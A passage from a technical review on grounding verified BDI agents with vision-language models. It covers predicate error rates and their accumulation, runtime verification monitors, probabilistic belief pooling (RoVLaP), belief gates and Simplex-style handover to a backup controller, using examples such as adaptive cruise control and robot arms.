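| Simulated blocks in 3D | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.881 |
| Simulated Tower of Hanoi in 3D | 0.950 | 0.763 | 0.841 |
| Simulated kitchen | 0.851 | 0.695 | 0.754 |

F1 doesn't distinguish missed predicates from falsely reported ones. A score of 0.95 could mean that the model missed almost 10% of the true predicates and reported no false ones, or that it found every true predicate but almost 10% of those it reported were false. Falsely reporting a predicate such as `safe` is far more dangerous than missing it.

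Azirar and colleagues conclude that modern models already excel at grounding. Their results support this more strongly for the blocks than for the kitchen, where even Gemini 3.1 Pro made a fair number of mistakes. Part of the difficulty in the kitchen and the Tower of Hanoi came from predicates that never change during a task. An engineer could write those into the agent's program by hand, so these scores may understate how accurate a real translation layer would be.

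Their system also solved 92% of the simplest household tasks in ViPlan and 40% of the hardest, far more than Merler and colleagues' planner. But for these tasks, it received the starting state as a written description instead of an image, so the improvement is not evidence that the model could read the household images.

### From one predicate to the whole state

In another test by Azirar and colleagues, which used simple two-dimensional pictures of blocks, Mistral Small got an F1 score of 0.969 for predicates, but a planner that used its descriptions solved only 32% of the problems. Mistakes about the goal, which the model read from text, partly caused the failures, but even with a small error rate per predicate, errors also accumulate across many predicates.

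If a model judges n predicates independently and is right about each with probability p, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ. For 13 predicates at 98%, this is 0.98¹³, or about 77%. Merler and colleagues note that a single task could require up to 120 answers, which makes the requirements much stricter:

| Accuracy per predicate | All 13 right | All 120 right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 77% | 9% |
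| 99% | 88% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

According to Yang and colleagues, one predicate with the wrong truth value can make planning fail. In one of their images, the Franka arm is holding the sponge, but GPT-5 marks this as false. If GPT-5 also marks the gripper as empty, a planner that needs the sponge to wipe a plate will first tell the robot to pick up the sponge, which the robot can't do because it is already holding it.

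A BDI agent is less sensitive to mistakes that are irrelevant to its current choice. When it is deciding whether to avoid a wall, for example, a mistake about whether a plate is dirty makes no difference. If the relevant guards contain three predicates, each assigned the correct truth value 98% of the time, all three are correct about 94% of the time.

The formula also assumes that mistakes about different predicates are independent, which was false for the Franka arm. If GPT-5's mistakes about `gripper_empty` and `holding` had been independent, it would have got both right in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the images. But both predicates depended on whether the model noticed the sponge, so it got them wrong in nearly the same images, and the true figure must have been close to 60%.

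For the two-armed robot, the accuracies in the table limit how often GPT-5 could have got the whole state right, without assuming that its mistakes were independent. It did so in about 82% of the images if no image contained more than one mistaken predicate, and in 88% if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Both figures are well below the 98.5% average.

### The same mistake fifty times

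Mistakes also add up over time. Suppose that a model judges `safe` from a car's camera and gives a false `safe` once in every 1,000 decisions on average. If these mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

At two decisions a second, 1,000 decisions take just over eight minutes. To keep the chance of any false `safe` in an hour below 1%, the error rate would have to be below about 1.4 in a million. To be 95% confident of that rate, an engineer would need the model to label more than two million representative test pictures without a mistake.

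But consecutive pictures from a car are nearly identical, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the next. Suppose the error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the mistakes come in runs of 50 because the model misreads a certain kind of scene for as long as the car is in it. The chance of at least one false `safe` in 1,000 decisions then falls from 63% to about 2%, but each run lasts 25 seconds.

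For the cruise control, these two patterns have very different consequences. Suppose the car is 50 metres behind the leader, slightly too close, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. A single false `safe` lets the car accelerate for half a second. At 2 metres per second squared, it gains 1 metre per second and closes the gap by 25 centimetres. The agent then loses the belief `safe` and brakes. This is dangerous only if the leader brakes hard at that moment.

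If the false `safe` persists, the car accelerates to the speed limit, say 36 metres per second, and stays there. It hits the leader after about 10 seconds, even if the leader never brakes. The average error rate is identical in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from this average alone which kind of car they have. To find out, they would have to test the model on continuous recordings of many scenes and record how long each mistake lasts.

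### When does looking again help?

A Gwendolen agent receives new percepts all the time, but how quickly it recovers from a wrong belief depends partly on whether the next image is any different. Merler and colleagues used settings that make a model's output deterministic, so the same question about the same image should always get the same answer. With these settings, a robot standing still in front of an unchanging scene would not correct an error by asking again.

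Moving can help a robot discover that a predicate was assigned the wrong truth value. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a robot that must put a book on a shelf. A radio is visible behind the robot's empty gripper, and the model classifies the robot as holding the book. The robot sets off for the shelf, where the mistake becomes apparent, and makes a new plan. In another example, the robot needs a bowl inside a closed cabinet. Nothing in the image indicates where the bowl is, so the robot keeps planning to drive to it and never finishes the task.

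Azran and colleagues also prove that if a robot combines the model's probabilities over repeated observations of an unchanging scene, it will eventually have a plan that works from the true state. They assume that every predicate is visible often enough, and that whenever a predicate is visible, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one by at least a fixed margin. Taken literally, the second assumption is very strong, because it means the model never chooses the wrong answer about a visible predicate. GPT-5 violated it by choosing the wrong answer about the sponge when the predicate was visible.

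A correct second answer may come too late if the agent has already drawn a conclusion from the first. A false `obstacle` belief disappears when the model stops reporting it, but beliefs that the agent adds itself remain. If the model misses the rubble in (5,5) once, at the wrong moment, the rubble-clearing robot rules out that square and has no reason to go back. A single false report of a second break makes the satellite's agent abort its manoeuvre.

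Some actions can't be undone. Yang and colleagues' two-armed robot can't pick up the knife again after dropping it on the table, so an agent that dropped it because one predicate was assigned the wrong truth value couldn't finish the sandwich.

A wrong belief may also prevent the action that would correct it. In one of Merler and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly assigned false to the predicate that an orange block was at the top of its column. The planner therefore rejected a possible move, found no other plan and stopped. A BDI agent would likewise have no applicable plan, and the blocks would stay where they were. In another example, the model classified an open window as closed, so the robot tried to open it. A Gwendolen agent with an "achieve" goal could repeat this indefinitely.

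Merler and colleagues tried telling the model about its previous answers and the action that had failed, but the success rate stayed at 47% for the blocks and rose only from 4% to 5% for the household tasks. A BDI programmer can instead limit the number of attempts and add a plan for what to do next, such as moving to a different viewpoint or calling a person.

### Comparison with a threshold

Dennis and colleagues give no error rates for the thresholds in their abstraction engines, so a direct comparison with these models isn't possible. But it is fairly easy to work out where a threshold on a calibrated sensor will go wrong. Suppose the satellite's pressure sensor has random errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 (a made-up figure). With the limit at 1, a working thruster would look broken this often:

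| True pressure | Chance that a reading falls below 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 31% |
| 1.05 | 0.6% |
| 1.10 | About 1 in 3.5 million |

Nearly all the mistakes happen close to the limit, where they are least serious because a pressure of 1.01 is hardly different from 0.99. If these mistakes cause trouble, the engineer can use two limits, so that `broken(x)` appears below 0.95 and disappears only above 1.05.

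A vision-language model can also make mistakes far from any such boundary. A person looking at the Franka arm could clearly have told whether it was holding the sponge. Nobody could have calculated before the test that the sponge would cause problems and the teapot wouldn't.

Thresholds can also repeat a mistake, because a stuck sensor gives the same wrong reading each time. A low pressure might also have a different cause, such as an empty tank, so that the reading is accurate but the conclusion is wrong. The advantage of the sensor is that an engineer can connect it to a known pressure, measure its error and repeat the test later to check for drift.

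Comparing models with simple sensors matters only for predicates that both could evaluate. A simple sensor could probably evaluate `reachable`, one of the predicates that models judged least accurately in the household tests, because a robot that can measure the distance to an object can compare it with the length of its arm. No common sensor measures whether a plate is dirty, and GPT-5 made no mistakes on that predicate.

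## Checking beliefs while the system runs

A vision-language model will sometimes give the agent a wrong predicate, even after careful testing. Runtime verification checks for problems during operation. A program called a monitor receives events from the running system and compares them with a formal description of what should happen. The monitor follows only the current run, so it does far less work than a model checker and can operate alongside the robot.

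With AJPF, the obvious things to monitor are the assumptions built into a structured environment. If the agent encounters a combination of predicates on the road that AJPF never tested, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor should alert someone.

### One description, two programs

Ferrando and colleagues (2018) write such assumptions once, as a trace expression, a formula that describes the permitted sequences of events. Their software generates two programs from this formula. The first is the Java verification environment that AJPF uses before deployment. The second is a monitor in Prolog, a logic programming language, for use after deployment. If an engineer wrote the two programs separately, the monitor might check different assumptions from the ones the proof relies on.

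An event is the appearance of a shared belief, its removal, or an action by the agent. One assumption for the cruise control is that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Suppose neither `safe` nor `driver_accelerates` is currently present. In slightly simplified notation, the trace expression for this situation is

S₀ = ( +safe : S₁ ) ∨ ( ( −safe ∨ −driver_accelerates ) · S₀ )

A plus sign means that a belief appears, a minus sign means that it is removed, ∨ means "or", and the colon and the dot both mean "followed by". If `safe` appears, the monitor moves to state S₁. If the abstraction engine removes a belief that wasn't there, the monitor stays in S₀. The formula has no option for `+driver_accelerates`, so the monitor reports a violation if the driver accelerates now.

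The whole assumption needs three states:

| State | Beliefs present | If `safe` changes | If `driver_accelerates` changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Neither | Move to S₁ | **Violation** |
| S₁ | `safe` | Move to S₀ | Move to S₂ |
| S₂ | Both | **Violation** | Move to S₁ |

The last row is stricter than its English version. A driver may start to accelerate at a safe distance, and then the car in front brakes. `safe` disappears while the driver's foot is still on the pedal, so the monitor reports a violation even if the driver reacts perfectly a moment later.

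Trace expressions can also combine several assumptions, each checked only against the events relevant to it. The formulas soon become hard to read, so in 2021 Ferrando and colleagues added a language in which an engineer can write `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe`. Their software compiles this into a trace expression.

### The monitored cruise control

The 2018 experiment used the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. AJPF then checked the same braking property as in the 2021 rerun described earlier, where one assumption differed.

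| Verification environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, written by hand | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Unstructured, generated from a trace expression | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Structured, generated from a trace expression | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The first two rows have the same number of states, which suggests that the generated environment behaves like the hand-written one. Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that a generated environment always matches its trace expression, and they list this as future work.

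Such a proof would be useful, because generating both programs from one description keeps them consistent only if both translations are correct. The 2018 paper's formula for choosing subsets requires exactly one of two mutually exclusive events, where it should require at most one. Taken literally, it means the driver is always pressing one of the pedals. AJPF would then never test the case where the driver is pressing neither, and the monitor wouldn't report that case, because the trace expression allows it. This may be only a misprint, and the 2021 paper has a different formula.

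The researchers also ran the monitor with the modified program that lets the driver override the agent. When a driver accelerated unsafely in the motorway simulation, the monitor detected the violation as soon as `driver_accelerates` appeared without `safe`. It only logged an error, so it did not prevent the crash.

The monitor is fast enough for a car. In the 2021 tests, it took about 0.5 milliseconds per event on average, didn't slow down as the run got longer, and used little extra memory.

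### A false predicate that looks plausible

The monitor gets its information about beliefs from the predicates that the abstraction engine adds to and removes from the shared beliefs. It never receives the camera image or the distance reading that the engine translates into those predicates.

Suppose a vision-language model supplies `safe` to the modified cruise control, while a sensor on the pedal supplies `driver_accelerates`. Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, so the gap has to be more than 55.1 metres. The car starts with neither belief, and the driver presses the accelerator:

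| True gap | Model's output | Events the monitor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Nothing | `+driver_accelerates` | Violation |
| 50 m | `safe` | `+safe`, `+driver_accelerates`, `accelerate` | No violation |
| 80 m | `safe` | `+safe`, `+driver_accelerates`, `accelerate` | No violation |

In the top row, the model has missed a safe gap. The monitor detects the forbidden combination, but it can't determine whether the driver or the model is at fault. In the middle row, the model wrongly reports a safe gap and the car accelerates towards the one in front. The events are the same as in the bottom row, where everything is fine, so no monitor that receives only these events can distinguish the two cases.

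A monitor can detect some false predicates because they conflict with earlier events. Ferrando and colleagues simulated the Curiosity rover and assumed that the command to open the mast always makes the agent believe the mast is open. They then made the mast fail. After the command, the monitor would accept only the belief `mast(open)` as the next event. The next event was instead a command to turn the wheels, so the monitor reported a violation.

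If a vision-language model had been watching the mast, the monitor would have reported the same violation when the mast opened but the model failed to detect it. If the mast had jammed and the model had classified it as open, the monitor would have reported no violation. The monitor also detected the violation only when the rover started its next movement. An agent that waited for `mast(open)` before doing anything else might produce no further event, so the monitor would never report the failure without a timer.

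An engineer could write similar rules for other predicates. For the robot arm with the sponge, a rule could require that `holding(sponge)` disappear only after the arm has released something. The monitor would then report a violation if GPT-5 stopped reporting `holding(sponge)` halfway through a movement. It would also report one if the sponge had actually slipped out, which is useful to know. But if GPT-5 had never reported that the arm was holding the sponge, there would be no change to detect.

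### Reading probabilities from the model

A monitor of this kind receives only the model's final answer. Azran and colleagues also use the model's confidence. Their method, RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning), queries a vision-language model about each predicate and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". Before a model produces a word, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and RoVLaP reads these probabilities directly. If "unknown" is the most likely answer, RoVLaP sets the probability that the predicate is true to 0.5. Otherwise, it sets it to the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

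It then pools the answers over successive observations. If p is the probability from the latest image, the rule is

new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the robot starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a cabinet is open. An image that gives an 80% probability of "open" multiplies those odds by 4. The probability that the cabinet is open is then 80% after one such image, 94% after two, and 98.5% after three. An "unknown" result leaves the odds unchanged.

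This calculation counts each image as independent evidence. If the robot stands still and the model makes the same mistake about three nearly identical images, the robot's confidence in a false belief rises to 98.5%.

The rule also never discounts old observations, which could be dangerous for a car. If a model reports `safe` twice a second for 20 seconds and the gap then becomes too small, it would take another 20 seconds of equally confident answers to the contrary to return the probability to its starting value. An engineer who used pooling for `safe` would have to let old evidence expire quickly.

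### Removing impossible states

RoVLaP next combines the probabilities of separate predicates into probabilities for whole states. It multiplies them as if the predicates were independent, removes states that the task's rules make impossible, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

Take a robot arm that can hold only a sponge, so that exactly one of `holding(sponge)` and `gripper_empty` must be true. With made-up probabilities of 0.6 for `holding(sponge)` and 0.7 for `gripper_empty`, the calculation is:

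| State | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the sponge and empty | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Impossible |
| Holding the sponge, not empty | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 39% |
| Not holding the sponge, empty | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | Impossible |

If the software had simply taken the likelier answer for each predicate, it would have chosen the top row, which is impossible.

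RoVLaP then selects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a threshold, and looks for a single plan that works from all of them. With a threshold of 90%, it keeps both remaining states. The robot could open its gripper over the table and then pick up the sponge, which works whether or not it was holding the sponge at the start. If a bowl might be in a closed cabinet, RoVLaP has the robot open the cabinet before fetching the bowl.

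RoVLaP keeps updating the probabilities during execution. It replans if the next action might be impossible in one of the selected states, those states have become too unlikely, or the plan has ended without reaching the goal.

### How well it worked

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on household tasks from ViPlan. They removed the information about hidden objects that the original benchmark supplied from the simulator, and used GPT-4.1, which is well behind today's models, for every method:

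| | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success when the model chose the actions | 20.0% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Success when the model gave true-or-false predicates to a planner | 40.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Success with RoVLaP | 86.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

On the hard tasks, RoVLaP also called its planner less often, an average of 1.9 times compared with 10.3 for the planner that received true-or-false predicates.

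These improvements are large, but the experiment was probably small, since the percentages fit 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. RoVLaP's first plan was valid as often as the ordinary planner's on the medium tasks (50%) and the hard tasks (22.2%), so its advantage there must have come from what it did after the first plan.

The researchers also excluded several types of task because RoVLaP's planner sometimes ran without ever returning a plan or reporting failure. They excluded these tasks for all the methods, regardless of the results. Still, a real robot using this planner would have got stuck on them.

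Azran and colleagues prove that the selected states always include the true state if the errors in the probabilities add up to less than the threshold. With 13 predicates and a probability of 0.98 for the correct value of each, the errors add up to 13 × 0.02 = 0.26, which is below a threshold of 0.9. But if the model gives a probability of 0.98 to the wrong value of just one predicate, the total is 0.98 + 12 × 0.02 = 1.22, and the guarantee no longer applies. The method therefore helps most when the model has low confidence in the values it gets wrong.

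If no plan works from all the selected states, RoVLaP can also lower its threshold, searching for the highest value at which a plan exists. That seems reasonable for putting away books, but for a car or a satellite, an engineer would probably prefer it to stop if the threshold falls below a fixed minimum.

### Gates between the model and the beliefs

Another approach is to check each proposed belief before the agent adopts it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) states in BDI terms that a generative model may propose beliefs, but that the agent's architecture has to adopt and revise them by explicit rules.

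*VReAct* (2026), a design for language-model agents, defines a gate as a deterministic check written in ordinary program logic. The filter that accepts only predicates from a fixed vocabulary is a simple gate. A stronger one compares the model's output with independent evidence. For the sorting arm, a gate could weigh each object and reject the label "paper" for anything over 500 grams, which would stop the arm from recycling a brick. A plastic wrapper labelled "paper" would still get through because the gate checks only weight. *VReAct* notes that gates in general miss errors they don't test for.

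For the cruise control, a gate could accept `safe` only if a distance sensor also shows a large enough gap. If the sensor was right, the gate would block the false `safe` that the monitor missed. But an engineer with such a sensor hardly needs the model for this predicate. Gates are more useful where a sensor can rule out some wrong answers but can't give the right one, as with the scales.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides a belief update into three stages: propose, verify and commit. A language model extracts a claim from an incoming message, along with the passage that supports it and the change it would make to the agent's beliefs. If information about the claim is missing or contradictory, the software marks it "unknown" and requires verification before any lasting change with serious consequences.

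The design separates uncertainty about a claim from uncertainty about whether the model extracted it correctly. If a fault report reads "thruster x may be broken", confidence in the extraction can be high even though the thruster may be fine. The software also records where evidence came from and compares the agent's commitment to a belief with all the evidence for it. An engineer could use these records to prevent a robot from counting three nearly identical images as three independent observations.

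*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes an even stricter agent, in which no output from the language model changes the agent's state directly. Something the agent has noticed can reach the highest level of acceptance only if it appears in a rule that has passed a test. Before acting, the agent records what the rule predicts, and ordinary code then compares the prediction with what happened. A robot arm could test `holding(sponge)` this way by predicting that its fingers will stop before they close completely.

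The agent completed no tasks in 52 runs with these gates. This doesn't prove that the gates caused the failures, but there is so far no evidence that an agent with such strict gates can complete a task.

### Does the verified program have to change?

AJPF's proof is about a particular agent program, so it matters whether a check needs anything new from the agent:

| Check | What the agent needs | Does AJPF have to check the agent again? |
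|---|---|---|
| A monitor that logs violations | Nothing | No |
| A monitor that tells the agent about a violation | A new predicate and plans for it | Yes |
| Pooled probabilities turned into the existing predicates by a cut-off | Nothing | No |
| A gate that withholds doubtful predicates | Nothing new, but a missing predicate must lead to caution | No |
| Pooling or a gate that can report "unknown" | A new predicate and plans for it | Yes |

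Where the answer is "no", the agent still receives only inputs from the old vocabulary, so anything AJPF proved in an unstructured environment still holds. Proofs that rely on assumptions may fail, because a gate that withholds `safe` but lets `driver_accelerates` through creates the combination that the structured check excluded. The monitor should come after the gate so that it receives the same predicates as the agent.

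A gate should also treat additions and removals differently. If it holds back every doubtful change, it may block the removal of `safe`, and the agent will keep believing in a gap that no longer exists. For `safe`, it makes sense to check additions but let removals through immediately. For the satellite, the gate could delay a second report of `broken(x)` until several readings agree, since the agent aborts its manoeuvre in response, but the delay wastes fuel if the report is true.

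RoVLaP's planner doesn't fit into a Gwendolen agent directly, because it produces new plans. But it could replace the satellite's continuous engine, which also generates plans while the system runs and gives the agent only their names. AJPF's proof would still apply, assuming that planning and plan execution succeed.

### Handing over control

If a monitor detects a violation after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or reasoning about whether the current situation is safe. They point out that a violation isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a driver who presses both pedals breaks an assumption but may not crash. Their monitor can't distinguish harmless violations from serious ones, which matters more when the translator is a model. If the driver keeps the accelerator pressed and the model, answering twice a second, wrongly drops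 `safe` 1% of the time, the monitor could report 72 violations an hour, which is too many for a person to take over each time.

Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor can switch from a high-performance learned controller to a simpler, verified one. For the cruise control, the backup would need its own distance sensor, because if it relied on the model's `safe`, the same mistake could affect both controllers.

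Switching to the backup can leave the agent program unchanged, but switching back is harder. The published cruise control agent records the belief `accelerating` just before it requests acceleration. If the model keeps wrongly outputting `safe` while the backup brakes the car and then returns control, the agent will still believe it is accelerating. It won't request acceleration again until the car reaches the speed limit, the agent loses the belief `safe`, or the driver brakes.

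Restarting the agent would clear this belief, but a newly started agent won't brake by itself if the gap is already too small. The backup should therefore keep control until its own sensor shows that the gap is large enough.
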